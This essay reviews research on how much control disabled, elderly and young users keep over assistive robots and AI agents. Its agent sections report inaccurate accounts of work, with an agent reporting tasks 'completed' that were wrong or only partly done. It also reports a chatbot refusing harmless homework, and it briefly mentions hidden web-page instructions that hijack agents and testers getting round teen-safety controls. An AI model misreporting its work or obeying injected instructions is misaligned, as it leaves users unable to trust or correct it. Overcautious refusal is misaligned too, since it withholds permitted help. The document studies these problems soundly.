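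Collier and colleagues suggest using the disagreement angle to estimate a person's sense of agency while the robot is moving, because larger angles tended to go with lower ratings. A robot could then reduce its help when the angle grows. But the angle may be misleading for some of the people who need help most. If a user's hand shakes, a robot that filters out the tremor will often depart from the user's exact command, and the user may feel more in control as a result. The angle also can't be calculated when the user gives no command, such as when a feeding arm brings a bite by itself.

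In the second part of the experiment, participants could turn the dial whenever they liked while picking up a bottle or a golf ball. The dial started at 0.5 on every trial. In 66.7% of the 192 trials, the participant didn't change the setting once the trial was under way. The setting averaged at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of trials and near 1 in about 20%, and it stayed at 0 in about 5%.

Most people may have ended up with an equal share of control because they left the dial where it was, rather than because they wanted an equal share. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced people, and that using the dial while steering may have been too much effort. Researchers could test this by starting the dial at 0.2 for some people and 0.8 for others. If both groups moved it towards 0.5, that would be good evidence that people prefer an equal share. The default matters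 a great deal in a product, because someone who has only one usable control for the arm may never touch a second one.

People seem able to choose a setting when that is their only task. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) asked 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, to adjust how a robotic arm shared control with them, and all 17 settled on a setting. According to Collier and colleagues, the participants did not choose the setting that performed best, even after trying it.

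Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to disabled users. They did not recruit people who need an assistive arm, and over half of their participants were aged 18 to 24. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) provides some evidence that the difference matters. In that study, eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people differed in how they used a robot arm and in how difficult they found the tasks. Someone who can pick up a golf ball by hand may resent a robot's help, but the same help may feel like regaining some control to a person who has not picked one up for ten years.

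### When people accept more autonomy

Studies with disabled people do not show that they generally want less autonomous robots. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm to fetch objects from shelves in weekly sessions over three weeks. One group steered the arm manually. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm fetched it.

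By the end, the two groups took about the same time, because the manual group had improved so much with practice. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, report that the autonomous arm still required significantly less effort, but its users were no more satisfied. Their satisfaction averaged 2.00 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 2.19 for the manual group. With so few participants, that difference is too small to show that manual control is better, but the result suggests that saving effort isn't enough to satisfy people.

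People who had to click more were less satisfied, and this correlation was much stronger in the autonomous group (−0.90) than in the manual group (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a robot's. This makes sense, since people can try something different after their own mistake but can often only click again after the robot's. The community researcher who ate at home with the feeding robot described the same frustration, which he could escape by switching to manual control.

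Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how errors affect people's preferences for controlling a feeding robot. Ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from the robot, and eight others watched videos of it. In one version, the user chose how the robot should pick up each piece and when it should bring it. In others, the robot made one of those decisions, sometimes with a mistake the researchers had planned. The researchers found no significant preference between user control and the versions where the robot made a decision, although 18 people are too few to rule one out. They had also set up the robot so that the users' choices always worked, which may have made user control look better than it would be at home.

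Participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time, but failing to bring it to the mouth only about 25% of the time. People with more severe impairments gave higher ratings on questions about control, effort and daily use, perhaps because they had more to gain from a robot that could feed them. One participant favoured autonomy "unless there was an error", in which case he wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed.

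The way people give commands also affects how much control they want. Participants preferred voice commands when eating alone but a web page when eating with others, partly because talking to the robot interrupted the conversation. Someone might therefore want the robot to decide more at a family dinner than when eating alone, even if the food and the risks are the same.

Risk also matters. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 adults aged 18 to 34 about four imaginary household robots and used their answers to build a statistical model of how much agency people would feel with each one.

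| Robot | Predicted sense of agency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The user operates it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, and it then acts alone | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it acts alone | 1.5 |
| A hired professional operates it remotely | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user fully trusts them |

In the model, involving a third party lowers agency by 2.0 points, while letting the robot act alone lowers it by 0.9. Together they lower it by about 1.9, because the two effects overlap. People may therefore mind a robot's independence less than they mind someone else deciding what it does. However, the description of the robot that users could teach mentioned that they could take over with a controller, while the description of the manufacturer's robot did not. Some of the extra agency may have come from this override rather than the teaching.

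In one study, participants were happy to let a robot water plants or fetch the mail on its own. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they overwhelmingly preferred to operate the robot themselves, and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. But none of them used a robot in the study, and the researchers did not recruit people with physical disabilities. Operating a robot yourself is safer only if you can do it well. For someone whose hands shake, steering a fork near the face could be more dangerous than leaving it to the robot.

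Together, the studies suggest that people accept more autonomy from a robot when mistakes would be minor, when the robot works reliably and when doing the job themselves would be exhausting. Being able to set up the robot's behaviour in advance and take back control when it fails also seems to make people more willing to accept it. None of the studies tested all of these conditions together, and most were small, so designers should ask each user whether these conditions matter to them.

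How much control a user wants may differ from one part of a task to the next. The man who steered the fork to his own mouth did not want to define the obstacles around his wheelchair for the robot's planning software. "Totally automate that," he said. A participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, who had almost no movement below the neck, wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed.

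## Software agents that pause for the user's choice

Someone who eats with a robot arm can usually see where the fork is going and decide whether to stop it. A blind person who shops with a computer-use agent often can't monitor it this way. In the sparkling-water example, the agent had followed the instruction and the price was right, so nothing prompted the user to press stop.

### How often an agent chooses without asking

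That example comes from a one-week study in which Peng and colleagues had four blind or low-vision people use an agent in their web browsers for everyday tasks. The participants made 638 requests. The researchers set aside 22 greetings and compliments, 12 questions about what a website could do, and 28 impossible requests, such as booking a hotel on the retailer Target's website. The other 576 were feasible.

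The agent reported completing 484 of these. Two annotators checked the screenshots and logs and found that it had correctly completed only 189, so 295 of its reports (61%) were wrong.

| Why the report was wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed at the task | 113 | It added the "cheapest" item without sorting by price |
| The request left out something important | 107 | A flight search with no date or ticket type |
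| Several options fitted the request | 75 | Several drinks shared the lowest price |

In 182 of the 295 cases, the agent should have asked a question. Some of those users might have been happy with the result anyway, so 182 is not the number of bad outcomes. But an agent that reports "completed" after guessing a travel date gives its user no reason to check the date.

In follow-up interviews, the researchers found that in 95% of the cases where the agent chose for participants, they had not realised there was more than one valid option. This figure is rough because the interviews focused on only 12 ambiguous tasks. If it is about right, even a perfect stop button could prevent only about one in 20 of the choices the agent makes without asking, because users have to notice a problem before they can stop it.

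Checking every result by ear would defeat the purpose of using the agent. On the tasks covered in the interviews, participants took 42 seconds per task with the agent and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone, so three minutes of checking per task would use up the time saved.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Peng and colleagues built an agent called Morae that looks for preferences the user hasn't stated as it works. Before each step, it gives a language model (GPT-4o) the user's command, a screenshot, a simplified version of the page's code and a list of the actions so far. The model first identifies any critical actions, which reveal what the options are. For the sparkling water, these would include searching for the product and sorting by price, because the agent needs to find out which drinks are cheapest before asking about flavours.

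The model then writes questions about what might be unclear, such as whether more than one product matches or whether the user left out something the website needs. It answers each one "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed". A single "yes" marks the step as ambiguous. The model also checks whether it has collected enough detail for the user to make an informed choice.

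| Critical actions finished? | Anything ambiguous? | Enough detail for a choice? | What Morae does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Carries them out |
| Yes | No | – | Continues with the task |
| Yes | Yes | No | Gathers more detail |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pauses and asks the user |

When Morae pauses, it plays a distinctive tone and builds a short form with headings and standard controls that work with a screen reader. In the water example, the form lists the matching drinks with details such as flavour and rating. If someone asks for the fastest flight without giving a date, the form lists the missing details and any defaults already filled in. Morae then uses the answers to continue the task. Other sounds mark clicks, typing and completed actions. The user can also ask a second model to check the final result on the screen.

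The answer "not important and proceed" is the weak point, because the model is judging what matters to someone else. For example, it might ignore packaging, but a person with weak hands may care a great deal whether water comes in cans or screw-top bottles.

### How well the pauses work

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which involved an unclear preference. A pause counted as correct only if it came at the step the researchers had marked. They compared Morae with OpenAI's web agent, Operator, and with a simpler agent whose instructions told it to pause whenever a preference seemed unclear.

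| Agent | Success when the user had a choice to make | Success when there was no choice to make | Share of pauses that were correct | Share of necessary pauses made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction to pause | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Morae missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made, and about four in ten of the pauses it did make were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. Simply telling a model to ask when it is unsure worked much worse, so that instruction alone is not enough.

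Morae's overall success rate was 55.2%, compared with 53.1% for Operator, but Morae did better only on tasks that involved a choice and did worse on the rest. Its overall rate would be higher than Operator's only if more than about 42% of tasks involved a choice. In the field study, annotators found a choice that the agent had not asked the user about in 182 of the 576 feasible tasks (32%), though they may have missed some in tasks the agent never finished. With that mix, Operator would succeed about 54% of the time and Morae about 51%.

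Operator could still be the worse agent for a blind shopper. A needless question wastes some time, but failing to ask a necessary one can leave the user with the wrong flight without knowing it. A success rate that counts both mistakes equally doesn't reflect this difference.

Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and the agent from the field study to do shopping, calendar and document tasks. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the field-study agent. With Morae, they also made more choices that matched their preferences (about 4.0, compared with 3.0 for Operator and 1.9 for the field-study agent). Morae was slower, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for the field-study agent, but all ten preferred it.

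Some of that preference may have come from Morae's feedback rather than its pauses. Operator showed its work as a stream of pictures from a remote browser, which made it hard for participants to check the results with their own screen readers. The two-hour sessions were also too short to show whether people would tire of the questions.

One participant was comfortable with letting an agent continue alone but thought other blind people might want more pauses. Peng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, giving each step a score based on how unclear it is and how sensitive the user is to that kind of decision. The agent would pause when the score passed a threshold, which would be lower for a payment than for scrolling down a page.

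### What people would not delegate

In a diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, published in September 2026, GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands from blind users. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%.

GPT-5 also left 431 commands partly done, completing about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average. Agents asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14 sometimes changed only the font. One agent asked to save a Word file as a PDF found the right menu and selected PDF but never pressed Save. These users had already specified what they wanted, so they needed an accurate report of what the agent had and hadn't done rather than a question about their preferences.

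The success rate covers only the tasks people were willing to try. Some avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents. Some also gave up on whole types of task after repeated failures. For instance, trouble with advanced formatting in Word led them to avoid similar work in OneNote. The agent might have done worse on all the tasks they wanted help with.

Withholding a bank password from an agent that fails almost half the time is sensible, and probably a more dependable safeguard than trying to stop the agent halfway through a transfer. But it also leaves people without help they may badly want. Someone who can't use their bank's website with a screen reader may have to give the password to a relative instead.

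Today's stronger models would probably find more of the hidden menus and remember more of the instructions. But Kodandaram and colleagues tested only desktop applications, so their results provide little evidence about how well any model would shop online. They cite other research from 2026 in which agents performed worse under assistive-technology conditions, so a strong score on a standard benchmark may not mean that an agent will work well for a screen-reader user.

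Even a perfect model would still need to ask questions, because it can't find a user's flavour preference on a web page. An agent that remembers past orders could guess correctly more often, which would save time. But the user might find the remaining wrong guesses harder to notice, having stopped expecting them.

An assistant can also leave the actions to the user. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for the NVDA screen reader that examines the screen and gives step-by-step instructions. Twelve screen-reader users completed more unfamiliar tasks with it than with their usual tools, such as search engines and AI assistants, and reported less effort and frustration. Because the user presses every key, it is harder for the software to commit them to something without their knowledge, but its instructions could still leave out an option. This would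 be tedious for repetitive work, but one of Kodandaram and colleagues' participants said of an agent, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me."

### Confirmation, undo and spending limits

Asking for a preference is different from asking for confirmation. If an agent asks "Lime or orange?", the user learns that there is a choice, but if it asks "Buy this water for $1.25?", it is seeking approval for a choice it has already made. A blind shopper could say yes to the second question without learning that orange was available. An agent that confirms every purchase can therefore still make choices without asking the user.

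Participants in the diary study wanted an agent to check with them before it changed settings, modified or deleted files, or handled sensitive information. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said. An action's importance depends on whether the user can recover from a mistake, as it does for a robot. Opening a menu needs no confirmation, but sending a message does, because the recipient may read it before anyone can take it back, and so does filing a benefits form if correcting it could take weeks.

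It is tempting to confirm everything, but people who hear the same prompt all day tend to approve it automatically, much as the Therac-25's operators carried on past its error messages. The effect of asking more often depends on two rates:

share of harmful actions caught = share that trigger a prompt × share of those prompts the user really considers

An agent that asks for confirmation less often can help its user catch more harmful actions, if the user then considers a larger share of the prompts. Suppose an agent asks before every click, but its user considers only 30% of the prompts. The user can then catch at most 30% of harmful actions. If the agent asks only before risky steps, it might miss a fifth of the harmful ones, but a user who considers 90% of the prompts could catch up to 72% of all harmful actions. These numbers are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real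 ones over weeks of use. Needless pauses like Morae's could reduce the share of prompts that users consider.

Long prompts make this worse for someone who has to listen to them. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 418 exchanges between 11 blind people and an app that describes photographs. The app's answers were typically more than ten times as long as what the users typed, and participants wanted to adjust the length, for instance when they were in a hurry. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 60-word prompt takes 24 seconds, although many screen-reader users listen much faster. A short prompt such as "Three drinks at $1.25: lime, orange or plain?" contains what the user needs to choose. The agent can leave out ratings and ingredients until the user asks for them.

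Designers can reduce the number of prompts with a period in which the user can undo an action, or with a spending limit set in advance.

| Control | When the user acts | Suitable for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Before each action | Large payments, deletions, messages | The user approves without listening |
| Undo period | Shortly after the action | Document edits, orders not yet sent to the shop | The user doesn't know that anything went wrong |
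| Spending limit | Once, in advance | Small, regular purchases | A bad purchase costs less than the limit |

Stopping an agent is easy to confuse with undoing its actions. Mobilerun, which makes an assistant that operates phones, warns in its documentation that if a user stops a job, anything the assistant has already done "stays done". An undo period has to delay the final step or provide a reliable way to reverse it. For a blind user, it should also begin with a report of what the agent did, including any choices it made on the user's behalf. Peng and colleagues propose messages such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?"

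A spending limit requires no attention at the time of purchase, but it controls only how much the agent spends. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, an article for older readers, describes an early failure in which Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs, which a weekly grocery limit of $60 would have allowed. Regular shopping would be safer if, in addition to a limit, the agent gave the user a short spoken summary and an hour to cancel, and required confirmation before using a new shop or paying much more than usual.

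A limit enforced only by the agent itself may also fail, because a confused or manipulated agent may ignore it. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal in which the shop checks each purchase against a digitally signed record of what the user approved. The shop would refuse a purchase that broke the rules, even if the agent had full access to the user's account. A bank transfer or release of medical records could require fresh confirmation. This would protect users who can't monitor the agent, but only at shops that adopted it.

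### What OpenAI's dots offer

Operator and its replacement, ChatGPT agent, are no longer available. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the replacement asked for confirmation before high-impact actions and had a "watch mode" that required users to supervise it on certain websites. This kind of visual supervision is a poor fit for users who can't see the screen.

OpenAI's current consumer agents are called dots. Its *Introducing dots* (September 2026) describes them as "always-on" agents that can work on their own. They are for adults only, and since December they have been available with the cheaper ChatGPT Plus subscription. *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot can do alone, review its work and can pause it at any time. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can also set Custom Rules and that a separate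 check takes place before a dot acts.

Dots can also look for things to do. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This seems a good point to ask for approval, because the research is harmless but the request goes to someone else.

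Purchases go through a separate feature, ChatGPT Wallet, which is available only in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and says that agents never see the actual card details. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as a claim over a defective item.

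These are strong protections against theft and unauthorised spending. A dot that needed this approval could not buy $31 eggs without giving its user a chance to refuse. But the approval screen lists only the items, the total and the card, not the products the dot passed over. To avoid the sparkling-water problem, the dot would have to ask about flavours before it reached that screen. A fair test would be to have blind people order the cheapest water through a dot and then ask them what else they could have bought for the same price.

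Dots check with the user less often about logins than about purchases. Since 2 December, they have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. Someone who approves a login to check a delivery date may not realise that the dot could return to the account later. Xcelcor also reports OpenAI's warning that its defences reduce, but do not remove, the risk of hidden instructions on web pages tricking an agent into doing something its user never requested.

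Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Fraud checks can also cancel an agent's legitimate order. Sighted customers can usually finish the purchase themselves, but a blind customer who uses an agent because the website is hard to navigate may have no easy alternative. The agent should tell its user if an order fails, because the user may otherwise keep waiting for a purchase the agent had reported as complete.

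OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. On Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, this would move the user from approver to observer. This would spare people many prompts, but a blind user who can't easily observe what the agent buys would depend even more on the quality of the agent's reports.

For now, each purchase needs a face or fingerprint check, which helps establish who approved it but not whether they understood it. Someone who can't hold up a phone or reach its sensor may need a relative's help with the check, and the relative will then see the purchase and may have an opinion about it.

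## Caregivers, parents and guardians with control over the system

A relative who helps someone approve a purchase by fingerprint can also refuse to help, and many assistive systems give several people this kind of power. Suppose a woman with dementia talks to a home assistant. Her daughter sets its limits from another city, a paid carer silences it in the mornings, a nurse updates the medicine list, and the company changes the software. Each can overrule someone else, and often nobody has decided who prevails when they disagree.

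### Five kinds of safeguard

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment (mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11). They interviewed 31 participants directly and a doctor or relative for each of the other 14. About half of all participants used assistants that answer medical questions, 28 used health-management apps, 15 used memory-training tools and 12 talked to companionship chatbots.

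The researchers identified five mechanisms that these systems use to support or protect people.

| Mechanism | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Limits what it will say | A man asked if his dizziness was serious. The system said there were many possibilities and told him to contact a doctor. |
| Human oversight embedding | Brings in another person before the user can act | A man tried to change the time of a reminder. The app wouldn't let him until a second person confirmed by face recognition. |
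| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Prompts the user to think instead of giving the answer | A man couldn't find his medicine. The system asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he slowly remembered. |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Limits long or intimate conversations | A chatbot sometimes stopped talking to a man and told him to go and do something else. |
| Risk transparency and control | Discloses recording and risks, and offers settings to manage them | A woman saw a warning to leave a problem to her family. She didn't fully understand it, but she stopped. |

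Only the prompts to remember and think are meant to keep users exercising their own judgement. The other four mechanisms mainly reduce risk by restricting what the system does or who can authorise an action.

Nearly everyone with mild impairment described some conflict with these safeguards. The man with dizziness trusted the system more because it wouldn't diagnose him, but he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide alone. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A woman said "these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers", complaining that tasks she used to do by herself now took many steps and involved other people.

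The same safeguard can suit one person and burden another because they make mistakes at different rates. Suppose a relative must confirm every change to a setting and catches every mistake. For someone who would get 30 of 100 changes wrong, the rule prevents 30 mistakes but causes 70 needless requests. For someone who would get two wrong, it prevents two mistakes and causes 98 needless requests, each implying that a capable adult's word isn't enough.

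### Why the complaints fade

Conflict almost disappeared from the accounts of people with severe impairment. They used the systems less often and for simpler things, such as checking a reminder, and caregivers did more of the work for them. One caregiver said, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." Doctors and relatives often checked the AI's suggestions before passing them on, so the person never dealt with the system's restrictions.

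Some people may have become more content. A man with moderate impairment told Meng and colleagues that he would once have been quite angry, but that now "this kind of limited information is just right for me." A caregiver said of another person, "She just does whatever she's told." She may be content too, or she may no longer be able to work out what she objects to and say so, and an observer would see the same behaviour either way.

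Caregiver satisfaction is a poor test of a design. A system that takes every decision away from its user will produce few arguments, and a caregiver may rate it highly because of that. Meng and colleagues recommend also measuring how often users start an action themselves, question the AI's suggestions or change them. They also want designers to involve people while their impairment is mild, before it becomes harder for them to object.

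The study includes the 11 people with severe impairment only through caregivers' accounts, so it can't show how they felt. The researchers removed caregivers' guesses about feelings that nobody could observe. They also compared different people at different stages instead of following the same people as they declined. Participants with poor memories had to recall how they had used a system, with no logs to check their accounts against. The researchers say they derived the five mechanisms from the transcripts, but the headings in the interview guide resembled those mechanisms, so the questions may have steered people towards them.

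### Protection and the dignity of risk

Dignity of risk is the freedom to take reasonable risks. A11y Paradise's glossary entry *Dignity of risk* traces the idea to Robert Perske in 1972. Tanis and Lewis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of Risk*, apply it to people with cognitive disabilities who use AI, and include in it the freedom to accept a risk in return for learning and growth. Piper, in *Risk as a Right*, argues that caregivers and guardians often take this freedom from disabled people by over-protecting them. For example, an assistant that blocks every unfamiliar caller will stop some fraud, but it will also block an old friend calling from a new number.

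Those responsible for a person's safety can reply that people accept a risk only if they understand it. A man who has forgotten that the stove is on hasn't chosen to risk a fire, and neither have his neighbours. He also can't learn from a mistake he won't remember or survive. A carer who talks about respecting his choice may be leaving him alone with a danger.

Carers may also face consequences themselves when someone in their care has an accident. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, a study of care homes in Hunan, China, staff feared complaints from families, criticism from managers and financial penalties. Most didn't oppose independence outright, and some encouraged residents to try things while staff could watch. Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, collected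 more than 600 surveys from health staff in Nova Scotia. Most respondents thought the dignity of risk was at least moderately important, but most also named fear of liability and an excessive focus on safety as obstacles to it.

Fear of blame explains why carers restrict people, but it doesn't show that the restrictions are good for them. In *The provision of person‐centred care for care home residents with stroke*, a relative described a parent who had walked into the home and now used a wheelchair, because staff "do not want to have accidents". The relative thought the wheelchair had made the parent's mobility worse. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*, on dementia care in rural nursing homes, counts lost autonomy and confidence as harms alongside injury, and treats risk as something for the older person, the staff and the organisation to negotiate.

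The case for protection is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo and the person can't understand the danger even with help. It is weak for most of what a home assistant does, such as choosing when to remind someone about a walk. Better software alone won't settle the matter, though. If a care home fines its staff for every fall, they will probably choose the strictest settings available.

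### Supported decision-making

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means the law must treat their decisions as theirs. States must also give them access to the support they need to make those decisions. This is supported decision-making, in which a helper explains the options and the person chooses, unlike substitute decision-making, such as traditional guardianship, in which someone else chooses for them.

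A small change in an app's design can turn a caregiver from someone who helps a person decide into someone who decides for them. One participant in a study by Meng and colleagues gave his phone to his daughter after an app told him not to decide by himself. She read the advice and told him what to do. A more supportive app would have asked her to explain the advice and then asked him what he wanted.

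The scope of Article 12 is disputed. The UN committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that states must replace substitute decision-making altogether. It also rejected using tests of mental capacity to justify taking decisions away from people. If nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on their own view of the person's best interests. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances.

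The committee's view fits most household decisions well. It is harder to apply when someone in a confused state insists on turning off a gas alarm. She clearly wants the alarm off, but presumably she also doesn't want to die in an explosion, and a helper has to decide which wish to act on.

### Permissions for a home assistant

Suppose Ruth, who has mild dementia, lives alone and has an AI assistant that reminds her to take her medicine, turns off the stove if she leaves a pan unattended, and calls for help if she falls. Her daughter Anna lives in another city, a carer visits every morning, and a nurse manages her medicine list. One workable set of permissions follows.

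| Action | Ruth | Anna | Carer | Nurse | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the assistant | At any time | Only functions that Ruth has agreed to | During visits | Medicine reminders | Only for a dangerous fault |
| Restart it | At any time, once any fault is fixed | With Ruth's agreement | With Ruth's agreement | Medicine reminders, with Ruth's agreement | With Ruth's agreement |
| Change its limits | Yes, after a short warning if the change is risky | Can suggest changes | Can suggest changes | Medicine list only, after talking to Ruth | No |
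| Read its records | All of them | Emergency alerts | Instructions for the visit | Medicine records | Fault reports that Ruth agrees to share |
| Remove someone's access | Anyone's | Only her own | Only their own | Only their own | At Ruth's request |

Letting a caregiver restart a device is harder to justify than letting them stop it, because someone who switches one off usually has a reason. If Anna could restart it from her phone, she could overrule Ruth's decision to stop it. But stopping isn't always safer. If Ruth turns off fall detection while a friend is visiting, the assistant should tell her that it can't call for help and offer to turn detection back on that evening.

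Records need separate permissions because people need different information. The nurse needs to know whether Ruth took her tablets, but not what Ruth said about her daughter. Anna needs to know if Ruth falls, but a full log would also show Anna when Ruth got up, who visited and how often Ruth forgot something.

The power to remove people is the easiest to abuse. A relative who could lock out everyone else could leave Ruth with nobody to notice mistreatment, so Anna can remove only herself. But a fraudster could persuade Ruth to remove Anna. It would be sensible for Ruth to name a friend or an independent advocate in advance, and for the assistant to tell that person about any removal. The assistant shouldn't rely on telling Anna, because she may be the person Ruth needs to get away from.

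### When capacity varies from day to day

Ruth may understand the stove well at ten in the morning but not at eight in the evening. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 defines capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. An unwise choice doesn't by itself prove that a person lacks capacity. An assistant could work similarly, with no single setting that marks Ruth as "incapable".

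If Ruth asks one evening to turn off the stove's safety cut-off, the assistant tells her in one sentence what could happen and asks her to explain it back. If she can, it does as she asks. If she still can't after a second, simpler explanation, it leaves the cut-off on until morning and offers to call Anna. Ruth can still refuse her reminders, phone anyone she likes and stop the assistant from talking. The next day she gets all her permissions back without having to ask, and the assistant tells her what happened.

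Meng and colleagues suggest that systems could adjust themselves using signals such as slow responses. That is reasonable for offering more help, but risky for taking control away. Suppose Ruth is confused on 10 days out of 100, and a detector judges 90% of both good and bad days correctly. It will flag nine of the 10 bad days, but also nine of the 90 good ones. If the system restricted her whenever a day was flagged, she would be fine on half of the days it did so. The system should therefore respond to a flag only by using shorter sentences or offering help.

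Ruth could also decide on a good day what should happen on a bad one. She might agree to let Anna keep the cut-off on but not screen her calls. If Ruth objects on a bad evening, her earlier and present wishes conflict. It seems right to follow her earlier wishes only where the harm could be serious and permanent. Even then, the UN committee might object that she had lost the decision because of a test of her understanding.

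### Parents and teenagers

Unlike adults with dementia, children usually need more control as they grow up. Parents also have an authority over their children that Anna doesn't have over Ruth. But most chatbot controls are blunt. According to *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), they mainly set whether, when and where a child can use AI. Google's Family Link, for instance, lets a parent turn the Gemini chatbot on or off. Parents want features that let them step in at the right moment and understand what their child is doing.

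ChatGPT offers more settings. OpenAI announced its parental controls in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) and launched a version called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who links accounts with a teenager can turn off memory, voice and image generation, adjust the filter for sensitive content, and set quiet hours when the chatbot is unavailable. Parents can also stop OpenAI from using the conversations to improve its models, which it may otherwise do by default. They can't read any conversations, but OpenAI alerts them to serious self-harm concerns and possible eating disorders, and notifies them if it closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

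A teenager can't change the settings a parent manages, but can decline the invitation to link accounts or end the link at any time. Ending the link notifies the parent and stops further alerts. The controls therefore depend on the teenager's consent, which protects a teenager whose parent is abusive or intrusive but also lets a teenager in trouble opt out. Adults have a separate option called Trusted Contact, which lets them choose one person for OpenAI to notify about a serious suicide concern.

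The alerts have done poorly in tests. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the campaign group Common Sense Media, posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent. None of these accounts produced an alert. Longer tests on two other accounts produced two alerts each. On the account they used before the August launch, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious message. On the later account, both came within an hour.

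The Tech Times UK headline *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the later result sound worse than it was. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the 450 messages warranted a crisis referral, but a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each one. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. OpenAI, which disputed the findings, told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the new accounts had been linked for longer.

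The institute concludes that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. That may be right, but the accounts that produced alerts were paid and the new accounts were free, so the type of account could also explain the difference. The institute receives funding from makers of some of the products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026).

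Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested an earlier version of the controls with a simulated child's account. Conversations about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes triggered alerts, but those about fraud, privacy, hate speech and malware never did. OpenAI doesn't currently promise alerts on those four subjects, so this looks more like a limit of the design than a malfunction. The chatbot also refused some harmless schoolwork, such as anatomy homework, without telling the parent. A parent who received no alerts could mistakenly conclude that nothing had gone wrong and that nothing useful had been blocked.

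Other controls are easy to avoid. Parents can schedule study hours, when the chatbot starts by giving hints instead of answers, but the institute's testers got round this by deleting one tag from the message box. Teenagers can also register as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages from accounts with a stated age of 19, sometimes saying they were 13, and OpenAI's age-prediction system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The institute also found no meaningful difference between the experiences of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, although a parent might reasonably want one.

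Many younger children use chatbots before these controls are available to them. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a survey of 1,211 young Americans in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, though the most popular ones set a minimum age of 13. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for over three hours at a stretch. Readers can learn little from that average about the few teenagers who most need an alert.

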